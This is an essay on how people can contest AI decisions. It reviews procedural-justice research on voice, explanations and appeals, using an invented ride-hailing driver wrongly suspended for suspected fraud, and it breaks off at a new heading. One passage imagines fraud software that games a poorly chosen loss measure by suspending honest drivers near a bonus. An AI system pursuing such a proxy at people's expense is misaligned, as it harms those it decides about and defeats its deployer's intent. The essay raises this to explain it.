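# Contesting AI decisions: what procedural justice research implies for the design of appeals

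## What it means to contest an AI decision

To contest an AI decision is to challenge something an AI system has decided or done, and to ask someone to review it and change it if it was wrong. AI systems now help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, which students are accused of cheating, and which parked cars get a fine. Each decision involves an affected person, who bears the consequences whether or not they use the system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide or act. Lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and designers have all written about how the affected person might contest such decisions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also studied how people react to fair and unfair procedures of many kinds.

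Take a driver who works through a ride-hailing app. One morning she cannot log in. Overnight, fraud-detection software suspended her account because she had carried the same passenger on eleven short trips in two weeks, a pattern that also turns up when a driver and an accomplice fake rides to collect bonuses. The passenger was a kidney patient on the way to dialysis. (The driver is invented, though complaints from real ones have already cost Uber a fine.)

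She first needs to know that the app is not simply broken, that software suspended her, and which rides it counted against her. She cannot reply to the words "suspected fraud" alone. Next she needs a way to answer, such as by sending in the clinic's address or a note from the passenger. Someone with the power to lift the suspension then has to read what she sends, which rules out a support agent who can only repeat the policy. If she turns out to be right, the company has to reopen her account, clear the fraud flag so that it does not lead to another suspension next month, and perhaps pay her for the lost days. If any of these steps is missing, the others are nearly worthless to her. Together, the notice, objection, review and remedy make up a contestation channel.

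### Contestability and its neighbours

A decision process is contestable if the people it affects can challenge an outcome and have it reconsidered and changed. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) uses much the same definition, based on mechanisms for disputing, reviewing and revising automated outcomes. Some writers require less, such as Huang and Grote (2026), who define contestability in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. By that definition, the driver has contestability once the app gives her enough information to build a case, even if she has nobody to send it to. Huang and Grote also want procedural support, but they leave it out of their definition.

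People most often confuse contestability with explanation. An explanation tells the driver why the software suspended her. A popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that her account would still be open if she had seven trips instead of eleven. This tells her something about the software, but it does not yet give her a reason why the company should reverse the suspension, and it may not lead her to one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined counterfactuals and two other standard explanation methods and concluded that, even combined with sound human intuitions, they reveal only that the model errs in the person's case or a similar one. The driver may be right that seven trips and eleven should not be treated so differently, but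 the mistake could just as well be that the software leaves the account of a driver with seven trips open.

Recourse means changing oneself to get a different result next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The applicant can then find an internship, and this information is valuable because people cannot plan around rules they cannot see. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contestation by time, since recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish them by what the person presumes about the decision. Someone who seeks recourse takes it as valid, while someone who contests it holds that it may be mistaken. The driver's case shows why this presumption matters. If she sought recourse, she would be advised to drive the same passenger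 less often, which would mean giving up an innocent and kind habit because it resembles fraud.

Human oversight, a person watching the system, is harder to separate from contestability because both involve a person in the decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes Amsterdam's parking enforcement, which has both. Cars with cameras scan number plates and check them against a national parking register. Where a payment is missing, an inspector looks at four photographs to see whether the car was, say, unloading or waiting at a traffic light, and in doubtful cases sends a colleague on a motor scooter to check. This review is oversight, and the motorist has no part in it and probably does not know it is happening. Contestation begins after the fine arrives, on a website where the motorist can see the photographs and has six weeks to appeal.

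Human oversight can also be superficial. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends assessing a human's involvement by factors such as authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that oversight may fail affected people, or even leave them worse off, if nobody checks whether it is effective. The legal scholar Claudio Sarra suggests one mechanism in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020). Sarra predicts that an employee who must either confirm the output of a usually efficient machine or explain to the organisation why it went wrong this time will always confirm it. This prediction rests on reasoning rather than measurements, but the incentive is easy to recognise.

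The driver can also complain, for example by writing an angry review of the app, but the company owes her nothing in return. To explain contesting, Sarra draws on the Roman *litis contestatio*, the moment in a lawsuit when the parties called witnesses and fixed the exact terms of the dispute for a judge to decide. Contesting in this sense requires the person to state a case with arguments, and the other side to take up that case and reach a judgment on it.

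### How much contestability requires

Three definitions recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how much they require of the deployer. The legal scholar Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design", which means that developers should build the possibility of a challenge into a system from the start. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada as saying that, at a minimum, users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in a given automated decision. The driver's company would meet that minimum by giving her, or a union acting for her, a reliable way to reach a person who can intervene.

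Sarra thinks this is too little. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lists the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest separately, so Sarra argues that they must be different things. A qualified employee could satisfy the right to human intervention by rechecking that the fraud software ran correctly and confirming the suspension, without ever speaking to the driver. For Sarra, contesting requires a "dialectical exchange" in which each party tests the other's claims. It also brings a right to be heard, a right to produce evidence and a decision-maker who is equally distant from both sides. That is a demanding standard for a company that suspends thousands of accounts, and much of the argument about appeals at scale is about whether a process that falls short of it still counts as contesting.

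Alfrink and colleagues give the broadest definition. They define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout a system's lifecycle, and say it sets up a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people who control the system. The lifecycle clause is new. Under it, drivers could dispute the repeat-passenger rule while the company was still building it, before it led to any suspensions, and their later objections would feed back into the design.

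Some computer scientists use "contestable" differently, to describe a system whose expert users, such as clinicians, can question its output and give it feedback. *Designing for Contestation* distinguishes this from giving decision subjects a way to appeal, and notes that it may not be appropriate for them to interact with the system itself at all. A driver appealing a fraud model's decision, for example, does not need a dashboard for tuning the model.

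### What makes a decision wrong

A decision can be wrong in more than one sense, and Freiesleben and colleagues supply definitions that fit the driver's case well. Let *y* be 1 if she committed fraud and 0 if she did not. The company wants to suspend fraudsters and nobody else, so the *normatively correct* decision is to suspend when *y* = 1. But the company cannot observe *y*. It has features, *x*, such as the number of repeat trips, which give some probability of fraud, *p*(*x*), and it must choose a threshold, *τ*, above which that probability is high enough to suspend. The *epistemically correct* decision is to suspend when *p*(*x*) > *τ*. The company's actual decision can differ from both, because it relies on a model's estimate of the probability and applies that estimate to recorded features that may contain mistakes.

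Suppose *τ* is 0.9. Even with perfect records and estimates, up to one in ten suspended drivers can be expected to be innocent, and the company accepted this when it set the threshold. Eleven short trips with one passenger may indicate fraud more than nine times in ten, and the driver may be one of the exceptions. In that case, the suspension is epistemically correct and nothing malfunctioned, but the decision is still mistaken because she is innocent.

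Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should lead a deployer, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The first is a wrong feature value, as when the log records somebody else's rides as hers. The second is predictive multiplicity, where several equally well-supported models give different predictions for her. The third is overruling evidence that the features left out, which they rank as the strongest ground because it bears directly on *y*. The dialysis clinic is evidence of this third kind, and inspecting the software would not have revealed it because the software never had it. That is a good reason to let affected people speak, whether or not speaking makes them feel better.

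### Fair procedures and procedures that seem fair

Most of the psychological research nonetheless measures whether people feel better. Early work on justice in psychology dealt with distributive justice, the fairness of outcomes. In the 1970s, researchers saw that people also care about procedural justice, the fairness of the way a decision is made (Bobocel and Gosse, 2015, *Procedural Justice*). Either can exist without the other, since a flawed trial may reach the right verdict on a guilty defendant and a careful trial may convict an innocent one.

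The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 the list of criteria that researchers still use. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, and Bobocel and Gosse describe them in nearly the same terms:

- consistency, meaning similar treatment across people and over time
- bias suppression, which keeps self-interest, favouritism and preconceptions out of the decision
- accuracy, or reliance on as much good information as possible
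- correctability, the existence of opportunities to modify or reverse wrong decisions
- representativeness, so that the process reflects the concerns of those it affects
- ethicality, or agreement with people's general moral standards

On Leventhal's list, correctability is separate from representativeness, the criterion under which most researchers place voice, meaning the opportunity to present one's views or evidence to the decision-maker. A company that heard the driver's side of the story but had no means of lifting a suspension would satisfy representativeness but not correctability. The list was largely speculative when it appeared. Tyler's interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts gave some support for treating correctability separately, since opportunities for error correction contributed independently to whether people judged that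 the authorities had acted fairly.

Tyler, however, measured whether people judged the process fair, and procedures sometimes seem fair when they are not. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the founding experiments of the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. When they asked American students to compare ways of settling a conflict, a strong majority picked the adversarial procedure, in which advocates argue for each side, as the fairest. Their experiments also showed that adversarial presentation gave a more biased selection of the available facts than an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral third party gathers the evidence. A high fairness rating therefore cannot replace a check on the facts, although these results do not prove that adversarial verdicts are less accurate.

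### Acceptance and correction

A contestation channel can therefore help people accept decisions that go against them, and it can correct decisions that are wrong. Writing on AI often conflates these two aims. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of an appeal process matters mainly because it affects perceived fairness and satisfaction. They point out, for instance, that people see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. A new reviewer may well catch more errors too, but that claim needs separate evidence.

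| | The person accepts | The person objects |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision is right** | The matter is closed, at little cost to anyone | Review takes time and ends where it began, perhaps with a better explanation |
| **The decision is wrong** | The error stands, and the deployer never hears of it | Review has a chance to find the error and undo it |

Acceptance is welcome when the company has caught a real fraudster, but it is a failure when the company has suspended the dialysis driver. She loses her income, and the repeat-passenger rule goes on catching others like her. The company's records show a suspension that nobody disputed, so the company sees it as a success.

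A hypothetical example shows how the two aims can conflict. Suppose the company suspends 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group objects. A reviewer sees 50 of the wrongful suspensions, and even if the reviewer catches every one, the other 50 stand. Suppose the company then rewrites its messages to be warm and respectful, and only a fifth of each group objects. Appeals fall from 500 to 200 and satisfaction probably rises, but only 20 wrongful suspensions reach the reviewer and the other 80 stand. MacCoun described the general danger well before AI made many such decisions. If people value voice and respect partly for their own sake, a deployer can supply both and still leave people open to manipulation and exploitation.

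(Silence is also not always acceptance. Some people who never object have merely given up.)

### Error, bad policy and misalignment

The cause of a wrongful suspension affects what an appeal can do. The usual cause is an error, in which the software screens for fraud, as the company intends, but wrongly flags the driver because of a bad record, a poor estimate or chance.

Or suppose managers know that their threshold flags many honest drivers, and keep it because replacing a driver costs less than paying a false bonus. The system is then carrying out a harmful policy as its deployer intended. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set this kind of dispute aside. Their grounds for reversal hold a deployer to its own principles, which offers the driver little help when those principles are the problem. She would have to argue that the company accepts too many false accusations, and a reviewer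 whose job is to apply company policy can do little about that.

Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and deployers intend. Imagine that the company trained its software to cut losses from bonus fraud but measured those losses by total bonuses paid. The software might then suspend honest drivers who are about to earn a bonus, since that also lowers the total. Nobody at the company asked for this or would defend it. Milder cases occur in practice. Huang and Grote's list of known cases includes the use of health costs to measure health needs, which costs may not adequately capture. The definition of misalignment can be stretched to include this, though many people would just call it a badly chosen measure, and the line between misalignment and ordinary error is not sharp.

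In all three cases, the driver sees the same locked account and the words "suspected fraud". If the cause was a one-off error, reopening her account mostly resolves the problem. If the software has learned to target drivers near a bonus, reopening her account helps her but leaves other drivers at risk. Someone would probably notice that pattern only after many objections had been sorted by the type of fault behind them.

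## Why people accept decisions that go against them

The company can sort objections by type of fault only if drivers object. Many people who lose never do, some because they think the company decided fairly. People react better to an outcome, even a bad one, when the process behind it seems fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. They have found it in courts, offices and laboratories, mostly with human decision-makers, but they disagree about why it happens. That disagreement matters for appeals because an appeal comes after the decision, when speaking up may no longer do much good.

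### Control and standing

In their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker divided control over a dispute into process control and decision control. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) defines process control as how far people can present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is whether they have any say in the decision itself. The driver who sends in the clinic's address is using process control. She would have decision control if the company needed her agreement before it could close her account. Litigants in an adversarial trial have plenty of process control and almost no decision control, yet most of Thibaut and Walker's students thought this arrangement was the fairest. People seem willing to let somebody else decide as long as they can put their own case.

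Thibaut and Walker gave a practical reason for this. Someone who controls the evidence can make sure the judge hears the facts in their favour, and so expects a better result. In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger called the opportunity to speak "voice", now the usual term, which he took from the economist Albert Hirschman. His experiment on pay also gave an early hint that voice can backfire, which researchers later called the frustration effect.

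In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different reason, which they called group-value theory. People care about belonging to groups, such as a workplace or a country, and they treat an authority's behaviour as evidence of their standing in the group. When a manager listens to the driver, the driver learns that the company considers her worth listening to, whatever it then decides. Tyler later named three things that people look for in an authority: neutrality, good intentions, and respect for their standing.

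The two explanations predict the same thing in most real procedures, because a hearing before a decision both improves a person's chances and shows respect. They come apart when speaking cannot change anything. If people value voice only for its effect on the result, a hearing that comes too late should be worthless to them. If voice also signals standing, a late hearing should still help, so long as somebody appears to listen. (Both explanations could of course be partly true.)

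### Speaking too late

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students who had to work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some students had no voice, some gave their views after the experimenter had set the goal, and others gave them beforehand. Within each group, some students received facts relevant to the task, some received irrelevant facts and some received none. The analysis covered 179 students.

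| | No voice | Voice after the decision | Voice before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness (out of 5) | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Acceptance of the goal (out of 10) | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.93 |

Students who spoke too late to affect the goal still rated the procedure 0.72 points fairer than students who never spoke, and speaking beforehand added another 0.55 points. Speaking too late accounted for an even larger share of the gain in acceptance. It added 1.34 points, and speaking beforehand added only 0.26 more.

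Students who spoke after the decision may still have believed they had some influence. Lind and colleagues therefore asked students how much control they felt they had, and repeated the analysis with that feeling held constant. If voice worked only through a sense of control, its effect should have disappeared. The effect shrank but did not disappear, which supports group-value theory, though not conclusively. A questionnaire measures a feeling of control imperfectly, so the remaining effect could still come partly or wholly from control that the adjustment missed. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites later research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect the result.

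A more basic problem with the comparison between early and late voice is that the students who spoke early also visibly won something. The experimenter first proposed a goal of 12 to them, listened to them, and then lowered it to 10. Nobody can tell from the means how much of their extra 0.55 points came from the timing and how much from the success.

An appeal is voice after a decision, so it would be natural to use the middle column as a forecast of how people will react to one. But the late speakers in the experiment could not change anything, and a real appeal can. The driver who sends in the clinic's address after her suspension, and gets her account back, has spoken late and won. The experiment had no such group, and it had no group that spoke early and lost. It therefore gives little support to the idea that an appeal must be a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand, at least as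 far as acceptance goes. (A hearing beforehand may have other advantages, such as sparing her the lost days.)

The experiment suggests that a company might win some acceptance with an appeal form that never changes a decision, provided that drivers feel heard. The students had little at stake, and a driver without an income may be harder to satisfy. Still, a rise in acceptance after a company introduces appeals is poor evidence that the appeals correct errors.

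### Expecting to win and feeling valued

Researchers had mostly measured people's sense of control and had not asked whether voice makes people expect to win until Hildreth and colleagues ran a contest to find out. In the contest, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box, knowing that the more creative half would receive $5. Some then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally did this but that this group would write about their hometowns instead.

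Voice raised students' expectations of winning by about half a point on a standardised scale, although everyone in the room had the same opportunity and only half could win. It also raised their fairness ratings from 6.48 to 6.88 out of 8. Both results fit Thibaut and Walker. But the students who most expected to win did not rate the procedure as noticeably fairer than the others did (the correlation was 0.035), so their optimism cannot explain why voice made the contest seem fair.

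A second contest, with 355 students, also measured how respected and valued they felt. When the researchers compared students who had voice with students who were openly denied it, this feeling accounted for more than half of the link between voice and perceived fairness, while expectations of winning again accounted for almost none. A third group wrote about their hometowns and never heard that anyone might give an explanation. Students with voice still perceived slightly more fairness than this group did, but neither feeling valued nor expecting to win explained the difference.

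This is fairly good evidence that people want more from voice than a better result. It is weaker evidence for group-value theory in particular, because students rated the procedure and their sense of being valued in the same questionnaire, and the two sets of answers overlapped heavily. Someone who thinks an experiment is unfair may well decide afterwards that the experimenter did not care about them.

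The raised expectations matter for appeals even if they do not explain fairness. Inviting drivers to object may lead many of them to think they will probably win, and a company that upholds most of its suspensions will then disappoint them.

### When procedure matters most

People who get what they want have less reason to examine how they got it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed studies that examined outcomes and procedures together, covering 45 independent samples. They reported that a fair procedure generally made more difference to people's reactions when the outcome was bad, and that a good outcome made more difference when the procedure was unfair.

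Suppose the company investigates drivers for fraud and then asks them to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to keep working for it.

| | Careless investigation | Fair investigation | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company suspends the driver for a week** | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Company clears the driver** | 7 | 8 | 1 |

A fair investigation improves suspended drivers' reactions by three points and cleared drivers' reactions by one. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Drivers suspended after a careless investigation react worst by far. But even in this example, drivers who lose after a fair investigation are less content than drivers who win after a careless one, so the pattern does not imply that procedure matters more than outcome favourability, meaning how far people get what they wanted.

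One study surveyed 218 laid-off workers while they queued for unemployment benefits, and another surveyed 106 researchers whose articles a psychology journal had rejected or returned for revision. When the researchers judged whether the decision was fair, the quality of the editor's explanation mattered more to those who had been rejected than to those asked to revise.

Folger's explanation for the pattern is that people feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better outcome and also think the way they lost it was unjustified. A good outcome removes the first thought, and a fair procedure removes the second. An explanation based more on self-interest is that losers use the procedure to judge how they might do next time. If it is fair, they can expect to do better, so one bad result bothers them less.

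The 45 samples should be read alongside the studies that did not fit, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main table includes only studies with a significant interaction on at least one major measure. A footnote gives five examples of studies with no such interaction on their main measures, and three in which the outcome mattered *more* when the procedure was fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld thought the measures too varied to pool, so they did not combine the effect sizes in a meta-analysis. The table's standard for support is also generous. One study of 79 employees disciplined by their supervisors found only 5 of the 18 interactions it tested, though that is more than chance would usually produce.

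The review is more credible because it included unpublished work and because studies from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands showed the same pattern as the American ones. Later results have been less consistent. In Hildreth and colleagues' second contest, the effect of voice did not differ significantly between winners and losers. The pattern therefore seems to be common but not universal, and the review does not report how large it is.

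The pattern also reverses for how people see themselves. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2003), in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, found that the outcome affects people's self-evaluations more when the procedure is fair. People can blame a careless process for rejecting them, but after a fair one they are more likely to conclude that the fault was theirs. An innocent driver who loses a dignified and thorough appeal might therefore think better of the company and worse of herself, even though the appeal got the facts wrong.

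### Reasons

Voice is only one feature of a procedure. A company can supply others without asking the driver anything, and the easiest to supply is a reason. In a laboratory experiment by Folger and colleagues, 60 women learned that a rule change had affected their result, which was poor. Half of them believed they would have done better under the old rules. A good explanation for the change reduced anger and resentment especially in this half, who could easily imagine having won.

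In *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) found that explanations strongly affected both people's judgments of fairness and their later behaviour. The effects were larger after unfavourable outcomes, which agrees with the pattern in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review. This is probably the most directly useful finding in the literature for anyone designing notices of adverse decisions.

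Shaw and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation, excuses and justifications, and found that excuses worked better. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) describes an excuse as an explanation in which the decision-maker admits that the event is bad but denies responsibility for it. In a justification, the decision-maker accepts responsibility but denies that the event is as bad as it looks. The ride-hailing company would be offering an excuse if it blamed its insurer for the suspension rules, and a justification if it said that strict rules protect honest drivers' bonuses.

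That finding should worry anyone who wants errors corrected. A justification gives the driver something to dispute, since she can answer that the rule did not protect an honest driver in her case. If she gets an excuse instead, she has to take her dispute to somebody else, or has nobody to take it to. The meta-analysis also counted complaints as a form of retaliation, along with theft and anger. That may be reasonable in research on workplace conflict, but the company would also learn about the dialysis passenger through a complaint.

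The evidence also has weak points. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that experiments have mostly compared an explanation with none, while field surveys have usually asked employees whether somebody explained the event *adequately*. In surveys the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who already trust their employer may be easier to satisfy. An explanation also has to seem sincere, and "suspected fraud" in a standard message probably would not count as an explanation.

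### Respectful treatment

The organisational psychologist Jerald Greenberg studied the effects of respect by measuring theft, whereas most studies ask people how they felt. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe the experiment, 102 students did clerical work and received either fair pay or less than they had earned. Greenberg separately varied how good the basis for the payment was and how sensitively the experimenter treated the students, then recorded how much money they took beyond what was theirs. Underpaid students stole the most when the experimenter treated them insensitively, and also when the basis for the pay was poor. Since students had money to gain by stealing, their behaviour is better evidence than answers on a questionnaire.

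Greenberg found a similar pattern among 732 clerical employees of a financial company that was introducing a smoking ban. The ban was hardest on heavy smokers, and their acceptance of it depended more than other employees' did on how thoroughly and considerately the company presented it.

Respectful treatment and good procedure usually go together, but they are distinct. *Justice at the millennium* (Colquitt et al., 2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, separated respectful treatment and adequate information from the formal procedure and the outcome. The four were moderately to highly related, but each contributed separately to people's overall sense of fairness. A company can therefore lose goodwill by sending a curt message, even if its rules are sound. It can also gain goodwill by sending a kind one without improving its rules, which is the danger MacCoun described.

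### Neutrality and consistency

Neutrality and consistency appear on nearly every list of what makes a procedure fair, but researchers have seldom isolated them. Among the studies in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table, the closest to a direct test of neutral decision-making is an earlier experiment in which Greenberg paid 192 students either for their relative performance or according to something arbitrary. Surveys usually combine neutrality with other qualities. In Folger and Konovsky's *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions* (1989), for example, employees who said their supervisor used consistent standards also tended to say the supervisor was honest and let them give their side. The statistical analysis combined these answers into a single factor called feedback. Employees who scored higher on feedback tended to trust their supervisor more and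 be more committed to the company, but the study doesn't show how much of this was due to consistency.

The Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos and colleagues studied consistency over time by testing how people responded when they did or didn't get the procedure they had been led to expect. People usually prefer to have a voice, but those who expected to have no say did not show this preference. This may help explain why, in Hildreth and colleagues' second contest, feeling valued accounted for the effect of voice only in comparison with students who knew they were missing the chance to have a say.

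If that is right, what a company announces in advance becomes part of the procedure. A driver who has read that she may appeal any suspension will probably take a refusal to hear her appeal as an insult. But expectations are a poor guide to what people are owed, because a company could lower them by never mentioning appeals. Its drivers might then be less offended by a refusal without being any better protected.

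### Voice after a decision

Since Lind and colleagues, some researchers have studied what authorities can do after making an unpopular decision. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023), in *Det är inte över förrän det är över*, a Swedish summary of their 2022 article, describe two survey experiments about the closure of a fictional school. In one, 2,911 people read about a closure in their own municipality. In the other, 3,704 people imagined that their own children attended the school. The researchers varied whether the politicians had talked with parents before the decision. They also varied whether officials told parents directly afterwards, whether they explained the benefits they hoped for, and whether parents could influence how the closure was carried out, for instance by helping to organise school transport.

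Among the people who imagined being parents, all three measures after the decision increased acceptance and trust. Dialogue beforehand also helped, but the later measures worked with or without it. This is encouraging for deployers who cannot hear everyone in advance, since a good process after a decision does not seem to depend on what came before. However, the summary gives no effect sizes, and its authors stress that a written story is very different from a real political process.

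The parents in the story could influence the buses but not the decision to close the school. This kind of voice differs from an appeal and is closer to letting the suspended driver choose when her week off begins. It may still be worth offering, since people who cannot reverse a decision often care a good deal about how it is carried out.

Folger and Konovsky studied something closer to an actual appeal. They surveyed 217 employees of an American factory about their latest pay rise, and asked how much opportunity they had after the decision to find out the reasons, express their feelings or appeal. Folger and Konovsky called this "recourse", though Huang and Grote use the word differently. Employees who reported more recourse trusted their supervisors more, even after the analysis accounted for the size of the rise and a general tendency to react negatively. But recourse had no clear independent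 link with satisfaction with the rise or commitment to the company.

The survey only weakly supports the idea that appeals make losing acceptable. The researchers asked employees about the opportunity to appeal, not about what happened to those who used it. They also averaged the appeal question with four others, and employees who trust a supervisor may just assume that the supervisor would listen.

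### Culture and the expectation of being heard

Most of these experiments took place in the United States or western Europe, where people often expect a say in decisions. In *Culture and Procedural Justice*, Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) suspected that people object to a lack of voice mainly because it breaches their culture's norms. They looked at power distance, the degree to which people regard inequality between those with more and less power as natural and even desirable.

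In the first study, 136 business students in the United States and 118 trade students in China imagined working for a company in the middle of major changes. One group read that a new manager consulted the staff, a second read that the manager did not, and a third read nothing about the manager's style. The second study compared 183 American students with 114 Mexican students and had no third group. The table gives the students' average commitment to the imagined company.

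| | Low voice | High voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (first study, out of 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (first study, out of 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (second study, out of 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (second study, out of 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Low voice reduced commitment in all three countries, most of all among the Americans. When the manager consulted the staff, commitment hardly differed between countries. In the second study, students' beliefs about power explained the cultural difference better than their nationality did. A third study found a similar contrast between Germany and Hong Kong. A fourth found that beliefs about power made the same kind of difference within a single culture, in employees' job performance as well as their attitudes.

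The differences are real but small. The interaction between culture and voice explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in commitment, and part of that effect came from how students read the story. The Americans saw a bigger contrast between the two managers than the Chinese or Mexican students did, although the descriptions were the same.

In countries where drivers object less to having no say in decisions, they would also report fewer of a company's mistakes. A company that operates in many countries would therefore have more reason to look for mistakes there, though it might instead conclude that it can offer fewer appeals.

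The table below rates the evidence that each feature makes a procedure seem fairer or a bad outcome easier to accept. The ratings do not cover whether the feature makes decisions more accurate, which these studies were not designed to measure.

| Feature | Strength of evidence | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| Voice before the decision | Strong, though the effect varies with expectations and culture | Many laboratory experiments, imagined scenarios and surveys |
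| Voice after the decision, with no power to change it | Moderate | A laboratory experiment with 179 students |
| Influence over how a decision is carried out | Moderate | Two large survey experiments about one fictional school closure |
| Opportunity to appeal | Weak | A survey at one factory, which cannot show cause |
| Reasons | Strong, especially after bad outcomes | A meta-analysis of 54 samples |
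| Respectful treatment | Strong | A meta-analysis of 183 studies, and experiments that include one on theft |
| Neutrality and consistency | Moderate for the two together, weak for each alone | A few laboratory experiments, and surveys that combine them with other qualities |

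## How much fair procedure can achieve

Most of this evidence is about whether a procedure seems fair. A deployer may want to know, more specifically, how much a better procedure would increase people's willingness to accept decisions that go against them. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue that, for governments at least, improving the procedure makes hardly any difference to this willingness.

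The researchers began in 2009 by surveying 500 journal articles on procedural fairness to see whether anyone had already measured this. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure, and just three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The other 448 articles compared people's opinions of a procedure with their other reactions, so they could not show what changing the procedure would do.

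### From procedure to acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues separate the procedure from people's opinion of it, and distinguish four effects:

- A is the effect of the procedure on how fair people think it is.
- B is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance.
- C is the effect of the outcome on perceived fairness, since losers tend to judge a procedure more harshly than winners do.
- D is the direct effect of the outcome on acceptance.

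Suppose the ride-hailing company starts hearing drivers before suspending them, and asks them to rate the fairness of the process and their acceptance of the result from 0 to 100. The hearing raises the average fairness rating by 30 points, so A is 0.3. Each extra point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points, so B is 0.4. Both effects are fairly large, but the hearing raises acceptance by only 12 points, because 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

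Clearing a driver raises acceptance much more. Suppose it also raises perceived fairness by 30 points (C = 0.3) and directly adds 30 points to acceptance (D = 0.3). The total effect on acceptance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.42, or 42 points. If the company only surveyed its drivers, it would find that those who think the process is fair are far more likely to accept the decision, and it might expect too much from a hearing.

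To estimate the real effects, the researchers ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with secondary school students, and a 28th with 1,001 adults from a random national sample. In most of them, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. Depending on the version, the decision was made by referendum, elected politicians or expert officials. In nine experiments, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 per class to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly assigned the procedure each class used to decide.

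The table summarises the coefficients from all 28 experiments. Each variable runs from 0 to 1.

| Effect | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure on perceived fairness (A) | 0.13 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance (B) | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| Outcome on perceived fairness (C) | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Outcome on acceptance, direct (D) | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Procedure on acceptance, total | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.18 |
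| Outcome on acceptance, total | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.53 |

On a seven-point scale, a typical change of procedure moved acceptance by about a quarter of a point, while getting the preferred outcome moved it by about two points. The total effect of procedure was statistically significant in only 7 of the 28 experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong as the procedure's, which understates the difference, since it was less than three times as strong in only five experiments. They also found no sign that procedure mattered more to losers than to winners, contrary to the pattern in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review.

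B is the least certain of these estimates, because nobody can assign people an opinion at random. Some people may accept a decision first and then decide that the process must have been fair. The total effect of procedure does not have this problem, because the researchers controlled the procedure themselves. (The 28 results are not fully independent, however, since some comparisons share participants.)

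The small total also depends on which procedures the researchers compared. Most experiments compared two procedures that people already find acceptable, such as a referendum and a local council vote in Sweden. A driver who learns that she has lost her income from an automatic message she cannot reply to has faced a much worse procedure than either.

Only two of the experiments varied voice, both in school classes. When experts decided how to spend the money, a discussion beforehand made the process seem fairer (A = 0.17). It raised acceptance by only 0.015, but with 118 students the margin of error allows for an effect of almost 0.1. When the class was going to vote anyway, the discussion did not make the process seem any fairer, but the two experiments together are only weak evidence against voice. One of the largest effects came from an experiment on neutrality, in which the experimenters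 sometimes made the class vote again to help the losing side. Acceptance was 0.14 higher in classes that voted without this interference. Removing an obvious injustice may therefore achieve more than refining a procedure that is already decent.

### Decisions about one person

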